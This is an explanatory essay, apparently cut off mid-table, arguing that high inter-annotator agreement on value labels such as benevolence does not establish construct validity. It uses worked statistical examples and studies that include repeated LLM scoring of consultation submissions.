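# Why high agreement on value annotations does not establish construct validity

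## What a value label measures, and how agreement is counted

Value annotation means labelling texts, acts or answers with the human values they express, such as benevolence, security or fairness. A research team writes a codebook of definitions, rules and examples, which annotators use to choose a label for each item. Suppose two annotators, working separately, both label the sentence "I gave up my Saturday to cook for the families at the shelter" as "benevolence". Their agreement shows that two people with the same codebook can reach the same answer. If they keep agreeing over hundreds of sentences, the team has good evidence that its procedure gives repeatable results. This doesn't establish whether "benevolence" is the right answer, which depends first on what the label is about.

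A value label could describe the sentence itself, in which case annotators report which value the words put forward, regardless of who wrote them or what actually happened. *EAVIT* (2025), which describes a system for identifying values in text, uses definitions of this sort. Its label "Benevolence: caring" covers arguments for helping people in one's group, so it can apply to a debater's argument even if the debater cares little about anyone.

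The label could also describe the person who wrote the text. *SOLAR* (2025) aims to characterise individuals by having a language model list the values in their comments and then match those values to a standard set from psychology. On this reading, the shelter sentence is evidence about the cook, though rather weak evidence, since the cook may have wanted company or admiration.

The label could also be about the act, and whether the cooking helped anyone. Judging that requires facts about the kitchen and the families that aren't in the sentence. If one annotator is judging the words and the other the writer's character, but both choose "benevolence", their answers still count as a match.

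### Benevolence, universalism and care

Most of the labels discussed here come from two psychological theories. One is the theory of basic values, which the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992. It defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and guide the life of a person or group. The original ten are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values are compatible and pursuing one value is likely to conflict with pursuing those on the far side. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) restates the theory and divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values.

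Schwartz defines benevolence as protecting and improving the lives of "people with whom one is in frequent personal contact", and universalism as "understanding, appreciation, tolerance and protection for the welfare of all people and for nature". Both concern the good of others. According to Schwartz and colleagues, two of the narrower values, benevolence–dependability and universalism–concern, differ only in the object of concern, which is the ingroup for the first and all members of society for the second. *ValueNet* (2021), a dataset for dialogue systems, draws the same contrast in its definition of universalism.

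The shelter sentence could fall on either side of this line because it leaves open whether the cook knows the families. Under the theory, universalism fits better if they are strangers, and benevolence fits better if the shelter is in a small town and the cook sees them every week. Both annotators may have chosen "benevolence" simply because the everyday word covers kindness to anyone.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, divides moral concern into domains such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care is concern for the suffering and well-being of others. It includes approval of kindness and of protecting the vulnerable, and condemnation of cruelty, which is why researchers often call it care/harm. The definition does not depend on how well the helper knows the person helped, so "care" would fit the shelter sentence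 whether or not the cook knows the families. An annotator who treats "benevolence" and "care" as synonyms will therefore choose some labels that are wrong under one theory but right under the other.

### From a definition to a label

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation is a form of measurement and that teams should treat it as one. They borrow four stages from the social sciences. A team first defines its concept explicitly, for instance by using Schwartz's definition of benevolence. It then builds an instrument, which here is the codebook and the screen on which annotators choose labels. Annotators apply the instrument to the texts. Finally, the team assesses how reliable and valid the labels are.

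Teams calculate agreement from the labels, which are produced at the third stage. If a codebook says "helping others" but leaves out the part about personal contact, part of the concept is lost at the second stage, yet annotators who follow the codebook faithfully will still agree closely with one another.

Reliability is the repeatability of a measurement across annotators, across repeat labels of the same text by the same annotator, or across versions of the task. Validity is whether the measurement is correct. The relevant form for a value label is construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the label as a measure of the value it names.

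The classic account of construct validity is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that a theory ascribes to people and that the tester assumes to show in test performance. A test needs construct validation when no available measure fully defines the attribute. The construct gets its meaning from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, a system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from this network and checking whether the scores bear them out.

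Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what it measures. But anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to deal with rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. They therefore add that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The negligible correlations are important evidence because a test of ambition would probably correlate with both. When two annotators give a text the same label, their agreement provides no comparable evidence of what the label measures. It is more like two clerks getting the same total when they mark the same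 answer sheet.

Cronbach and Meehl list good agreement between observers as one of four considerations in their description of how the thermometer replaced the sense of touch as the measure of temperature. The others are a statistical relation between the mercury column and felt warmth, greater regularity in physical findings such as melting points, and a theory that explains why mercury expands when heated.

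They are also wary of treating a human judge as the standard. In one of their examples, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The rating is another fallible sample of behaviour and may be no better than the test it is used to check. Value datasets often use a majority label as the standard in the same way.

Messick (1987), in *Validity*, went further and held that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires several lines of evidence. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) he described validity as a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl had already shown how to put rough bounds on that degree. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition is no part of creativity. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation in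 scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, squaring gives a tentative lower bound of 36% on the share of variation due to creativity. That share is then between 36% and 84%.

On Messick's view, the familiar kinds of validity are kinds of evidence for a single conclusion. The table applies them to a "benevolence" label.

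| Kind of validity | Question | Favourable evidence for a "benevolence" label |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labelled items look right to an informed reader? | A researcher reads fifty labelled texts and finds few oddities |
| Content | Does the codebook cover the whole construct and nothing foreign to it? | The rules include care for friends and kin and exclude charity to strangers |
| Structural | Do the labels relate to one another as the theory predicts? | Benevolence occurs with universalism more readily than with power |
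| Convergent | Do different measures of the same value agree? | Labels on people's texts match their answers to a values questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Do measures of different things stay distinct? | The labels do not simply follow topic, length or a warm tone |
| Predictive | Do the labels forecast an outside outcome that the value should influence? | Writers with many such labels later give more help to their friends |

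### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is badly misleading when a label is rare. Artstein discusses a task in which annotators look for mentions of gene renaming in a text of over 19,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), of which only about 200 qualify. Two annotators who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree on about 98% of the text, because neither marked anything there.

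Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by subtracting the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce. For two annotators the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of items on which the two labels match. Pₑ is the share that would be expected to match if each annotator assigned labels at random but kept their own overall label frequencies. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

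Here is an invented result for 100 sentences:

| | Annotator B: benevolence | Annotator B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: benevolence | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Annotator A: other | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 30 + 55 = 85 sentences, so Pₒ = 0.85. By chance they would both choose "benevolence" with probability 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, and both choose "other" with probability 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so Pₑ = 0.53. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68. The same calculation gives a kappa slightly below zero for the gene-renaming example, despite its 98% agreement.

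The correction for chance agreement is smaller when annotators choose among many labels. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, with two annotators per text, and had to choose one of Schwartz's ten values for each text. The pairs matched on 62.4% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.582. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 10%, roughly what ten equally used labels would give. The raw percentage is more than twenty points below the 85% in the invented table, while the kappa is only a tenth lower. Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels there were and how often each was used.

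Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed within items, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were unrelated to the items. Alpha calculates Dₑ from a single pool of everyone's labels, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies to estimate chance agreement. In the table above, the annotators disagree on 15 of 100 sentences, so Dₒ is 0.15. The pool holds 75 "benevolence" labels and 125 others, and two labels drawn from it at random differ about 47% of the time, so Dₑ is about 0.47. Alpha is then 1 − 0.15/0.47, again about 0.68.

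Alpha's advantage is that it accommodates any number of annotators, missing ratings, and scores as well as categories. For scores, the article on the R package *krippendorffsalpha* gives a version in which each disagreement counts as the squared difference between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a reliability coefficient for researchers who want to know how far they can trust their data to represent something worth analysing, but alpha does not identify what that something is.

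The formulas for kappa and alpha take only the labels as input. If every "benevolence" on both annotators' sheets were changed to "universalism", or even to "mentions food", all four cells of the table would stay the same and kappa would still be 0.68. So no value of kappa or alpha, even 1, can favour one construct over another. A very low value does count against validity, because labels that depend heavily on who gave them can have little stable relation to anything in the text.

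### Agreement as a stand-in for quality

Annotation teams largely know this already. Harvey and colleagues studied how such teams judge their own work. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and in November and December 2025 they held hour-long interviews with ten researchers from annotation teams in education, law and general machine learning. Eight of the ten checked some annotations by eye to see whether they passed the "sniff test", seven calculated agreement between annotators, and four compared annotations with trusted "gold" labels.

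Most interviewees who had managed projects aimed for high agreement. Four interviewees acknowledged that high agreement does not necessarily mean the labels are correct, but felt they often needed it for third parties to accept the annotations as valid. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Harvey and colleagues report that there is no clear threshold for good agreement, and cite an earlier count of 22 published agreement coefficients, many of them mathematically equivalent.

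Efforts to raise agreement can discard relevant information. One interviewee had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions in the testimony made it hard to decide whether an exchange should count once or several times, so the team enlarged the unit of text to raise agreement. A remark about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times then counted once, although the interviewee pointed out that repetition is part of what gives such remarks their effect on a listener.

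Other checks were much less common. Very few interviewees had asked annotators to label the same items again after an interval, and Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 reporting this. None of the ten interviewees reported testing discriminant validity. Because the team interviewed only ten researchers, all North American and recruited for their varied experience and opinions, we can't tell from the interviews how widespread the pressure from reviewers is. Their accounts do fit the published literature, which describes the same reliance on agreement.

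Some work on values also treats agreement as a design goal. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes an automated judge that detects Schwartz's values in text. After rounds of calibration between the judge and human annotators, the research team revised its definition of each value to make annotation more consistent, and reports a kappa of about 0.6 between humans and the judge. The revised definition of benevolence still restricts it to family, friends, partners and others in the in-group, as Schwartz's theory does. The kappa might have been just as high if the revision had dropped that restriction.

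The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (Hoover and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known collection of about 35,000 tweets with labels drawn from Moral Foundations Theory. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) included it in *The Proxy Presumption*, an audit of 17 papers that propose measures of social concepts. Their title refers to the habit of naming a convenient computed quantity after the concept of interest without enough validation. They coded seven kinds of evidence for each paper as "yes", "partial" or "no".

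The Twitter corpus receives a "yes" for its basis in theory, for content validity and for reliability, the last because its creators reported chance-corrected agreement. Convergent evidence is only "partial", because nobody had correlated the labels with an independent measure of moral foundations. Discriminant evidence is also "partial", because the categories are defined as distinct but had not been formally tested against influences such as topic or style. The corpus receives a "no" for predictive evidence. The other papers look similar. Eleven of the 17 receive a "yes" for reliability, one for convergent validity, one for predictive validity and none for discriminant validity.

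Li and colleagues made these verdicts themselves. They did not have independent raters code the papers a second time, and they say future work should improve on this. The corpus gets a "yes" for reliability because its paper reports a suitable agreement coefficient, but the rubric sets no minimum value. The coding looks generous on content validity. The rubric requires a formal study before use, such as a review by an expert panel, whereas the note on the Twitter corpus lists structured guidelines, annotator training and the handling of early disagreements. The "no" on predictive validity means that the 2020 paper contained no test against a real-world outcome, which leaves open whether the tweets labelled "care" would pass one.

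## Why annotators can agree closely and still miss the value

Two annotators who both label a text "benevolence" may have recognised the value, or they may both have responded to something that often accompanies it, such as a warm tone. Their agreement does not show which happened. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators can share a misreading of a concept, a mistaken assumption, or an interpretation of an ambiguous instruction. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), infer from consistent labels only that the annotators have come to understand the guidelines similarly. They add that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

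### A label with three parts

A simple statistical model makes it possible to work out how wrong annotators can be while agreeing closely. Suppose they give each text a score for benevolence instead of choosing a category, and that each score is a sum:

label = construct + shared cue + individual error

The construct is how strongly the text expresses benevolence as the theory defines it. The shared cue is anything else that moves all the annotators' scores for a text in the same direction. In this example, it is warmth of tone. Individual error, such as a slip of attention, affects only one annotator's score for one text.

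Variance measures how widely scores spread from text to text. In an invented example, the construct contributes a variance of 0.2 to each annotator's scores, the cue contributes 0.6, and individual error contributes 0.2. If the three parts are unrelated, the total variance is 1. Both annotators respond to the construct and the cue, so their scores share 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 of that variance and correlate at 0.80.

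A score and the construct share only the construct part, so their covariance is that part's variance, 0.2. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations gives their correlation: 0.2 / (√1 × √0.2) ≈ 0.45. The annotators' scores therefore correlate at 0.80 with each other but at about 0.45 with benevolence. Benevolence accounts for a fifth of the variance in each annotator's scores, and warmth for three fifths.

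The correlation between annotators depends only on the sum of the first two variances. Any other division of the same 0.8 gives the same agreement:

| Construct variance | Shared-cue variance | Error variance | Correlation between two annotators | One annotator's correlation with the construct | Large panel's correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
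| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

A team that knows only the 0.80 can't tell which row it is in.

The last column is for the average score of a very large panel. Averaging over k annotators divides the individual error variance by k, because their errors partly cancel. It doesn't reduce the cue's variance, because the cue shifts everyone's scores in the same direction. With the original variances, the reliability of the average is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/k), which is 0.95 for five annotators and 0.998 for a hundred. The average's correlation with the construct is √0.2 / √(0.8 + 0.2/k), which rises from 0.45 for one annotator to 0.49 for five and can't exceed 0.50 for any number of annotators. Hiring more annotators therefore brings reliability close to 1 but barely improves validity.

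The cue and the construct are likely to be related, since kind deeds and warm words often go together. If warmth and benevolence correlate at 0.5 across the texts, and the variances stay as they were, the annotators' ratings correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.72 with benevolence. The 0.72 is respectable, but much of it depends on the collection of texts. If the same annotators, with the same habits, rated a collection in which tone and benevolence are unrelated, their correlation with benevolence would fall back to 0.45. Such a collection might include many curt messages from people doing favours and many friendly advertisements.

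### The same problem with yes-or-no labels

Most value labels are categories, for which the gap between agreement and validity can be even wider. Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and mark "benevolence" whenever the tone is warm, which happens in 40 texts. Benevolence is actually present in 15 of those 40 and in 10 of the other 60.

| | Value present | Value absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
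| Marked "benevolence" (warm tone) | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not marked | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two annotators mark the same 40 texts, so their kappa with each other is 1. We can compare either annotator with the construct by treating the true values as a second annotator's labels. Each annotator is right on 15 + 50 = 65 texts, so observed agreement is 0.65. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55. Kappa with the construct is (0.65 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.22.

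The annotators miss 10 of the 25 benevolent texts, and 25 of their 40 marks are wrong. Someone who never marked "benevolence" would be right on 75 texts, ten more than the annotators, though with a kappa of 0 against the true values. Warmth is still a clue, since the value is present in 38% of the warm texts and 17% of the others. The mistake is therefore harder to notice, because anyone who looks through the marked texts will find plenty of good examples. A real team would have only the two annotators' sheets, which match perfectly, and no true values to compare them with.

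### Reliability as a ceiling on validity

Reliability does limit how valid a label can be. Divide a score into a repeatable part, T, and a random error that is unrelated both to T and to the construct, C. In the three-part model, T is the construct plus the shared cue. The random error contributes nothing to the score's covariance with the construct, so all of that covariance comes from T. It equals the correlation between T and C multiplied by their standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of the score and of C gives:

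r(score, C) = r(T, C) × (standard deviation of T / standard deviation of the score)

Reliability is the share of the score's variance that is repeatable, so the ratio in brackets is the square root of reliability:

r(score, C) = r(T, C) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the score's correlation with its construct can't exceed √reliability. In the model, reliability is 0.80, so the maximum is √0.80 ≈ 0.89. The actual correlation is 0.45 because the repeatable part of the score correlates with benevolence at only 0.50, and 0.50 × 0.89 ≈ 0.45.

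The ceiling is informative when reliability is low. A score with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate with any construct above 0.50. As reliability rises, the ceiling rules out fewer correlations, and at a reliability of 1 it rules out none. The yes-or-no annotators' labels have a ceiling of 1, but their correlation with benevolence is about 0.24.

*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) lists the cutoffs that researchers commonly apply to agreement coefficients, from a lenient 0.4, through a widespread compromise of 0.67, to Krippendorff's 0.8. If we treat these coefficients as reliabilities, which is only approximately right for categories, the labels' correlation with the value can be at most about 0.63, 0.82 and 0.89 respectively. A team that meets the strictest cutoff has shown only how high this correlation could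 be.

Agreement between two annotators is also an imperfect estimate of either one's reliability. Suppose an expert scores benevolence perfectly and a novice's scores correlate with it at 0.50, with errors unrelated to anything else. Their scores then correlate with each other at 0.50. Treating that figure as each annotator's reliability would cap their correlation with benevolence at its square root, 0.71, yet the expert's correlation is 1. The cap is correct when it is calculated from an annotator's own reliability, but agreement estimates that reliability well only when the annotators are about equally good.

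### Five runs of the same language model

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found a gap of this kind in real data, though their labels concerned worries about artificial intelligence rather than values such as benevolence. They used the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI, which received 857 submissions between February 2020 and April 2021. For 348 of these, they had both free text and the same stakeholder's answers to survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions).

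They had a large language model, Qwen3.5-397b, score each submission from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects, and repeated the scoring five times. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores is between documents rather than between runs. They then compared the scores with the survey answers.

| Subject | Intraclass correlation across five runs | Correlation with the survey answer |
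|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.995 | 0.029 |
| Rights | 0.996 | 0.176 |
| Explainability | 0.994 | 0.097 |

Repeatability this high puts the ceiling above 0.99 for all three subjects, but the safety scores have essentially no relation to how concerned the stakeholders said they were. Lin's concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in the level and spread of the scores, was at most 0.08 for every subject.

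The scores also did not distinguish between the subjects. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answer on explainability (0.162) as with the answer on rights (0.177). Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the model may have detected a general level of expressed concern instead of three separate concerns.

The wording partly explains this. The prompt asked whether a text talks about safety risks, while the survey, as described, asked how concerned the respondent was about them. A trade association can write pages about safety because it was invited to in the consultation, and still report only moderate concern in the survey. Nearly every stakeholder who mentioned safety expressed some concern, so the model's scores distinguished poorly between moderate and strong concern.

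Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then rewrote the prompt to have the model predict the survey answers, and included worked examples and a description of what each score meant. The correlations still ranged only from 0.046 to 0.163.

The mismatch was also systematic, differing by type of stakeholder. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both measures on a common scale and subtracted each stakeholder's survey score from their text score. Business associations averaged +1.00, so their texts stressed the risks more than their survey answers did, while public authorities averaged −0.70. In terms of the three-part model, something about an organisation's role or writing style shapes the text and affects all five runs in the same way. The study can't establish whether the associations exaggerated on purpose, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't claim that they did.

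Five runs of one model are more like one annotator doing the job five times than five people each doing it once, so their near-perfect repeatability is weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be. The survey is also an imperfect standard. Respondents may give the answer that looks good, and many may choose the top of the scale, which would lower any correlation. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina say that neither measure counts as the truth, and that they studied one model and one consultation. Their results show that the text scores can't replace the survey answers. The scores could still be a good measure of how much a submission focuses on safety, but that would need a separate test.

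### When agreement is evidence of validity

Agreement can be strong evidence that labels are right, and voting theory gives conditions under which it is. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between two options by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two premises. Every member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether any other is. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

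Condorcet's theorem is probably the best argument for treating the majority label as the standard. If annotators are each independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of eleven 92%.

Under the same premises, a team can calculate accuracy from agreement. Two annotators choosing between "benevolence" and "other" agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, they agree on a share p² + (1 − p)² of the texts. If they agree on 82%, p is either 0.9 or 0.1, since both values give 0.81 + 0.01. The team needs the premise that annotators do better than chance to rule out 0.1. With p = 0.9, a label on which both agree is right about 99% of the time (0.81 / 0.82).

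The conclusion depends just as much on the annotators' judgments being independent. Teams usually have annotators work separately so that they don't copy each other. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be statistically dependent even when voters don't influence one another, because anything that affects several voters at once will correlate their votes. Its examples include shared evidence, a shared language or set of concepts, and conditions such as noise or heat. If one annotator gets a text wrong, that is a sign that the text is misleading, so the next annotator is more likely to get it wrong too.

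Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent opinions?* (2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion. Which notion applies depends on how people interact and form their opinions, and on what evidence they all perceive. Annotators perceive much of the same evidence by design, since they read the same text with the same codebook.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out what happens to Condorcet's jury theorem when the truth affects jurors' votes only through a single body of evidence that they all see. In their model, each juror is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would, and the jurors' interpretations are independent given the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation, but the probability that the verdict is correct rises only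 toward the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Dietrich and List give the example of a hair that the wind carries from an innocent person to the scene of a crime. Adding competent jurors doesn't make the jury less likely to be misled by it.

Suppose the two annotators of the 100 texts still go by tone, but each judges it correctly only 90% of the time, independently of the other. Tone, when judged correctly, gives the right answer on 65 of the texts. An annotator is right when they judge the tone correctly on one of these texts or misjudge it on one of the other 35, so their accuracy is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62. The two annotators agree on 82% of the texts, with a kappa of about 0.63. A team that assumed their labeling errors were independent would conclude from this agreement that each annotator was right 90% of the time. The team would also expect a majority of eleven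 such annotators to be wrong hardly ever, although that majority would be right on only 65% of the texts.

Adding annotators even makes the labels worse on some texts. On the 25 texts that are warm but not benevolent, a single careless annotator is right 10% of the time, and only by misjudging the tone. In a large panel, the majority outvotes these accidentally correct labels, so the panel is almost never right.

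Unlike jurors, who have to infer a past event from incomplete evidence, annotators who label only what the words express have the whole text in front of them. They may still go wrong together because they share a habit of reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general theorem that covers this case, in which the common causes of people's judgments include shared perspectives as well as shared evidence. The theorem assumes that people are right more often than not across all circumstances taken together, but allows some circumstances in which most of them are wrong. Larger groups are still more reliable overall, but their accuracy levels off below 1.

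Agreement supports validity to the extent that a team has other reason to think that its annotators recognise the value and that their mistakes have different causes. Agreement between a trained annotator and someone who has never seen the codebook is better evidence than agreement between two people who trained together, because fewer influences could have misled both.

### Values defined by what readers perceive

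One could object that the warm texts aren't mislabelled. Perhaps all it means for a text to express benevolence is that readers think it does. A team might be interested in this, for instance if it wants to know how a company's public statements come across.

The objection is correct if the team defines the construct this way. In the three-part model, the shared cue then becomes part of the construct instead of a source of error, because it affects readers in general. With the same labels, the construct now has a variance of 0.8, one annotator's score correlates with it at 0.89, and a large panel's average correlates with it almost perfectly. The scores measure perceived benevolence well but measure benevolence as Schwartz defines it poorly, so a team has to say which one it claims to measure.

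Even under this definition, agreement doesn't fully establish validity, because the team must specify whose perceptions count. If "benevolent" meant only "what these five annotators call benevolent", they could never be wrong, and there would be nothing to validate. Jury theorems face a similar problem with moral judgements, because some philosophers doubt that there is any independent fact to get right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a fact about what a society already accepts would suffice, provided it exists before the group deliberates and votes. Likewise, perceived benevolence has to be a fact about a particular group of readers, such as the customers who receive the company's statements, and it can't depend on which annotators the team hired.

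The annotators are then a sample of those readers, and the sample may not represent them well. Five people from similar backgrounds may agree with one another but differ from the wider readership. Annotators who have studied a long codebook may no longer read as customers do. Effects of the task itself, such as the influence of which label appears first on the screen, would also still be errors, since customers never see the screen.

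Baden and colleagues doubt that teams can easily learn how other people read a text by instructing annotators to read as those people would. In a study of comments that allude to conspiracy theories, they considered telling coders to imagine a paranoid reader, who sees conspiracies wherever possible, or a mainstream one, who notices only blunt references. Either instruction would make coding more consistent, but coders would then be measuring how a certain audience supposedly receives the text instead of what the text contains. They would also be relying on assumptions about that audience that researchers have usually not tested. A team that wants to know how customers read a statement would do better to ask customers.

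Researchers can't defend a dataset this way if its definitions come from a theory, unless they change what they claim about it. Schwartz's benevolence, for example, requires a text to present the beneficiaries as members of the ingroup, and whether it does so doesn't depend on whether most readers notice.

### Disagreement that reflects the text

Baden and colleagues also challenge the idea that validity requires agreement. The usual view, which Artstein and Poesio share, is that inconsistent labels can't be valid because either someone is wrong or the coding scheme is unsuitable. Baden and colleagues reply that this view assumes every text has one right label. Some texts support more than one, so annotators who disagree may be reporting a real property of the text. They call this valid disagreement and describe three sources of it.

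The first is ambiguity, where the text contains too little information. During the 2020 presidential campaign, the columnist Thomas Friedman tweeted, "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" A coder recording which outcome he predicts could reasonably choose either. The sentence about cooking at the shelter is ambiguous in the same way, because it fits either benevolence or universalism.

The second is polysemy, where a text has several meanings at once. Baden and colleagues describe Palestinian protesters with a sign reading "We cannot breathe since 1948", which recalls the last words of George Floyd, whom Minnesota police murdered in 2020. The sign clearly criticises Israel. Whether a coder also records criticism of the United States, or of oppression everywhere, depends on how much of the allusion they take into account.

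The third source of disagreement is a coding scheme that offers two ways to record the same meaning. The American politician Stacey Abrams wrote that Trump "will likely not win". Coders had to record an outcome and its probability separately, so they could enter a likely defeat or an unlikely win. The two entries mean the same thing but count as disagreement.

Teams can remove most such disagreement with a rule. In their own project, Baden and colleagues told coders to attach the "not" to the probability in cases like Abrams's. The coders could then agree, but trivial differences in phrasing led to different codes for the same prediction. A team could likewise tell annotators in a value codebook to choose benevolence whenever a text doesn't identify the beneficiaries. Kappa would rise, and the dataset would record a personal connection that isn't in the shelter sentence.

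This changes what the reliability ceiling applies to, but doesn't overturn it. The derivation assumed that each text has one true score and that departures from it are random. If the shelter sentence supports both labels, the annotation should record the split between annotators, and reliability depends on whether that split repeats. Suppose ten of twenty annotators choose benevolence and ten choose universalism. If a second panel of twenty divides in much the same way, the measurement is repeatable even though individual annotators disagree half the time. Baden and colleagues, whose proposal centers on repeatability, recommend having many coders classify the same texts, estimating how much of the disagreement is specific to particular texts, and discounting that part when calculating reliability.

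However, the proposal would count some mistakes as valid. If half the annotators miss the sarcasm in a message praising a colleague's generosity, a second panel would probably split the same way, because the text is just as difficult for them. The disagreement is specific to the text and repeats, yet half the labels are wrong. A shared cue that sways only some of the annotators can produce the same pattern across a dataset.

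Baden and colleagues recommend that researchers also read the texts that coders label differently and judge whether each label rests on a defensible reading. This is slower than computing a coefficient, but the statistics can't replace it. A researcher who reads the texts can name the missing fact that the label for the shelter sentence depends on, and will find that half the panel overlooked something in the text of the sarcastic message.

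## How guidelines and training raise agreement

Most teams revise their annotation process before publishing labels. They try the codebook on a small sample, discuss the texts on which annotators disagree, and add rules for special cases. They then retrain the annotators, drop those who still differ from the rest, and have someone settle the remaining disagreements. Each step can raise agreement, but it improves validity only if it also makes the labels fit the value's definition better.

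Suppose a team wants to label benevolence as Schwartz defines it. In its pilot, half the annotators label the sentence about cooking for the families at the shelter as benevolence, and half label it as universalism.

### The pilot and the discussion

A pilot helps a team find unclear definitions. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that labelled comments on news sites for compassion, moral outrage and four other qualities. The team first ran two pilots on a crowdsourcing platform, each with 40 workers and more than 200 posts. In the first pilot, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 across the qualities. After the team refined its definitions, alpha ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second. The crowd workers didn't discuss the posts, so clearer wording probably explains much of the gain.

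Clearer guidelines may still define a value wrongly. Our imaginary team could add Schwartz's condition of frequent personal contact to its codebook, or it could count any unpaid help as benevolence. Either rule could raise agreement, but only the first would bring the labels closer to benevolence as Schwartz defines it.

After the pilots, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired two groups of four annotators for ten weeks. In three 90-minute training sessions, the annotators labelled examples separately and then discussed their answers. The researchers revised the definitions in response to these discussions and made no further changes after training ended. Each week, a researcher met with each group to review its agreement figures and the comments it had found hard.

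Alpha was 0.53 for moral outrage and 0.44 for compassion, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 in an earlier dataset labelled by crowd workers. Across the five qualities that both datasets covered, the average gain was 0.248. The two datasets had different annotators, though. The earlier workers followed a template and had no contact with the team, whereas the team had interviewed and selected the new annotators. It is therefore unclear how much the discussions contributed to the gain.

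Discussion can improve labels when annotators share facts. One annotator said that knowing little about Canadian politics made some comments hard to interpret, and a colleague could have supplied the missing background. But annotators also learn what their colleagues tend to choose. One said the meetings showed that the group was "more or less, on the same page". Changing a label to fit in with the group raises agreement just as much as changing it for a good reason.

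The three-part model from the previous section shows how much this matters. Suppose that before discussion the construct contributes a variance of 0.4 to each annotator's scores, a shared cue contributes 0.1 and individual error 0.5. Two annotators then correlate at 0.50. Discussion cuts individual error to 0.2, and the missing 0.3 can go to either of the other parts:

| | Correlation between two annotators | One annotator's correlation with the construct | Large panel's correlation with the construct |
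|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| After, if annotators learned the definition | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
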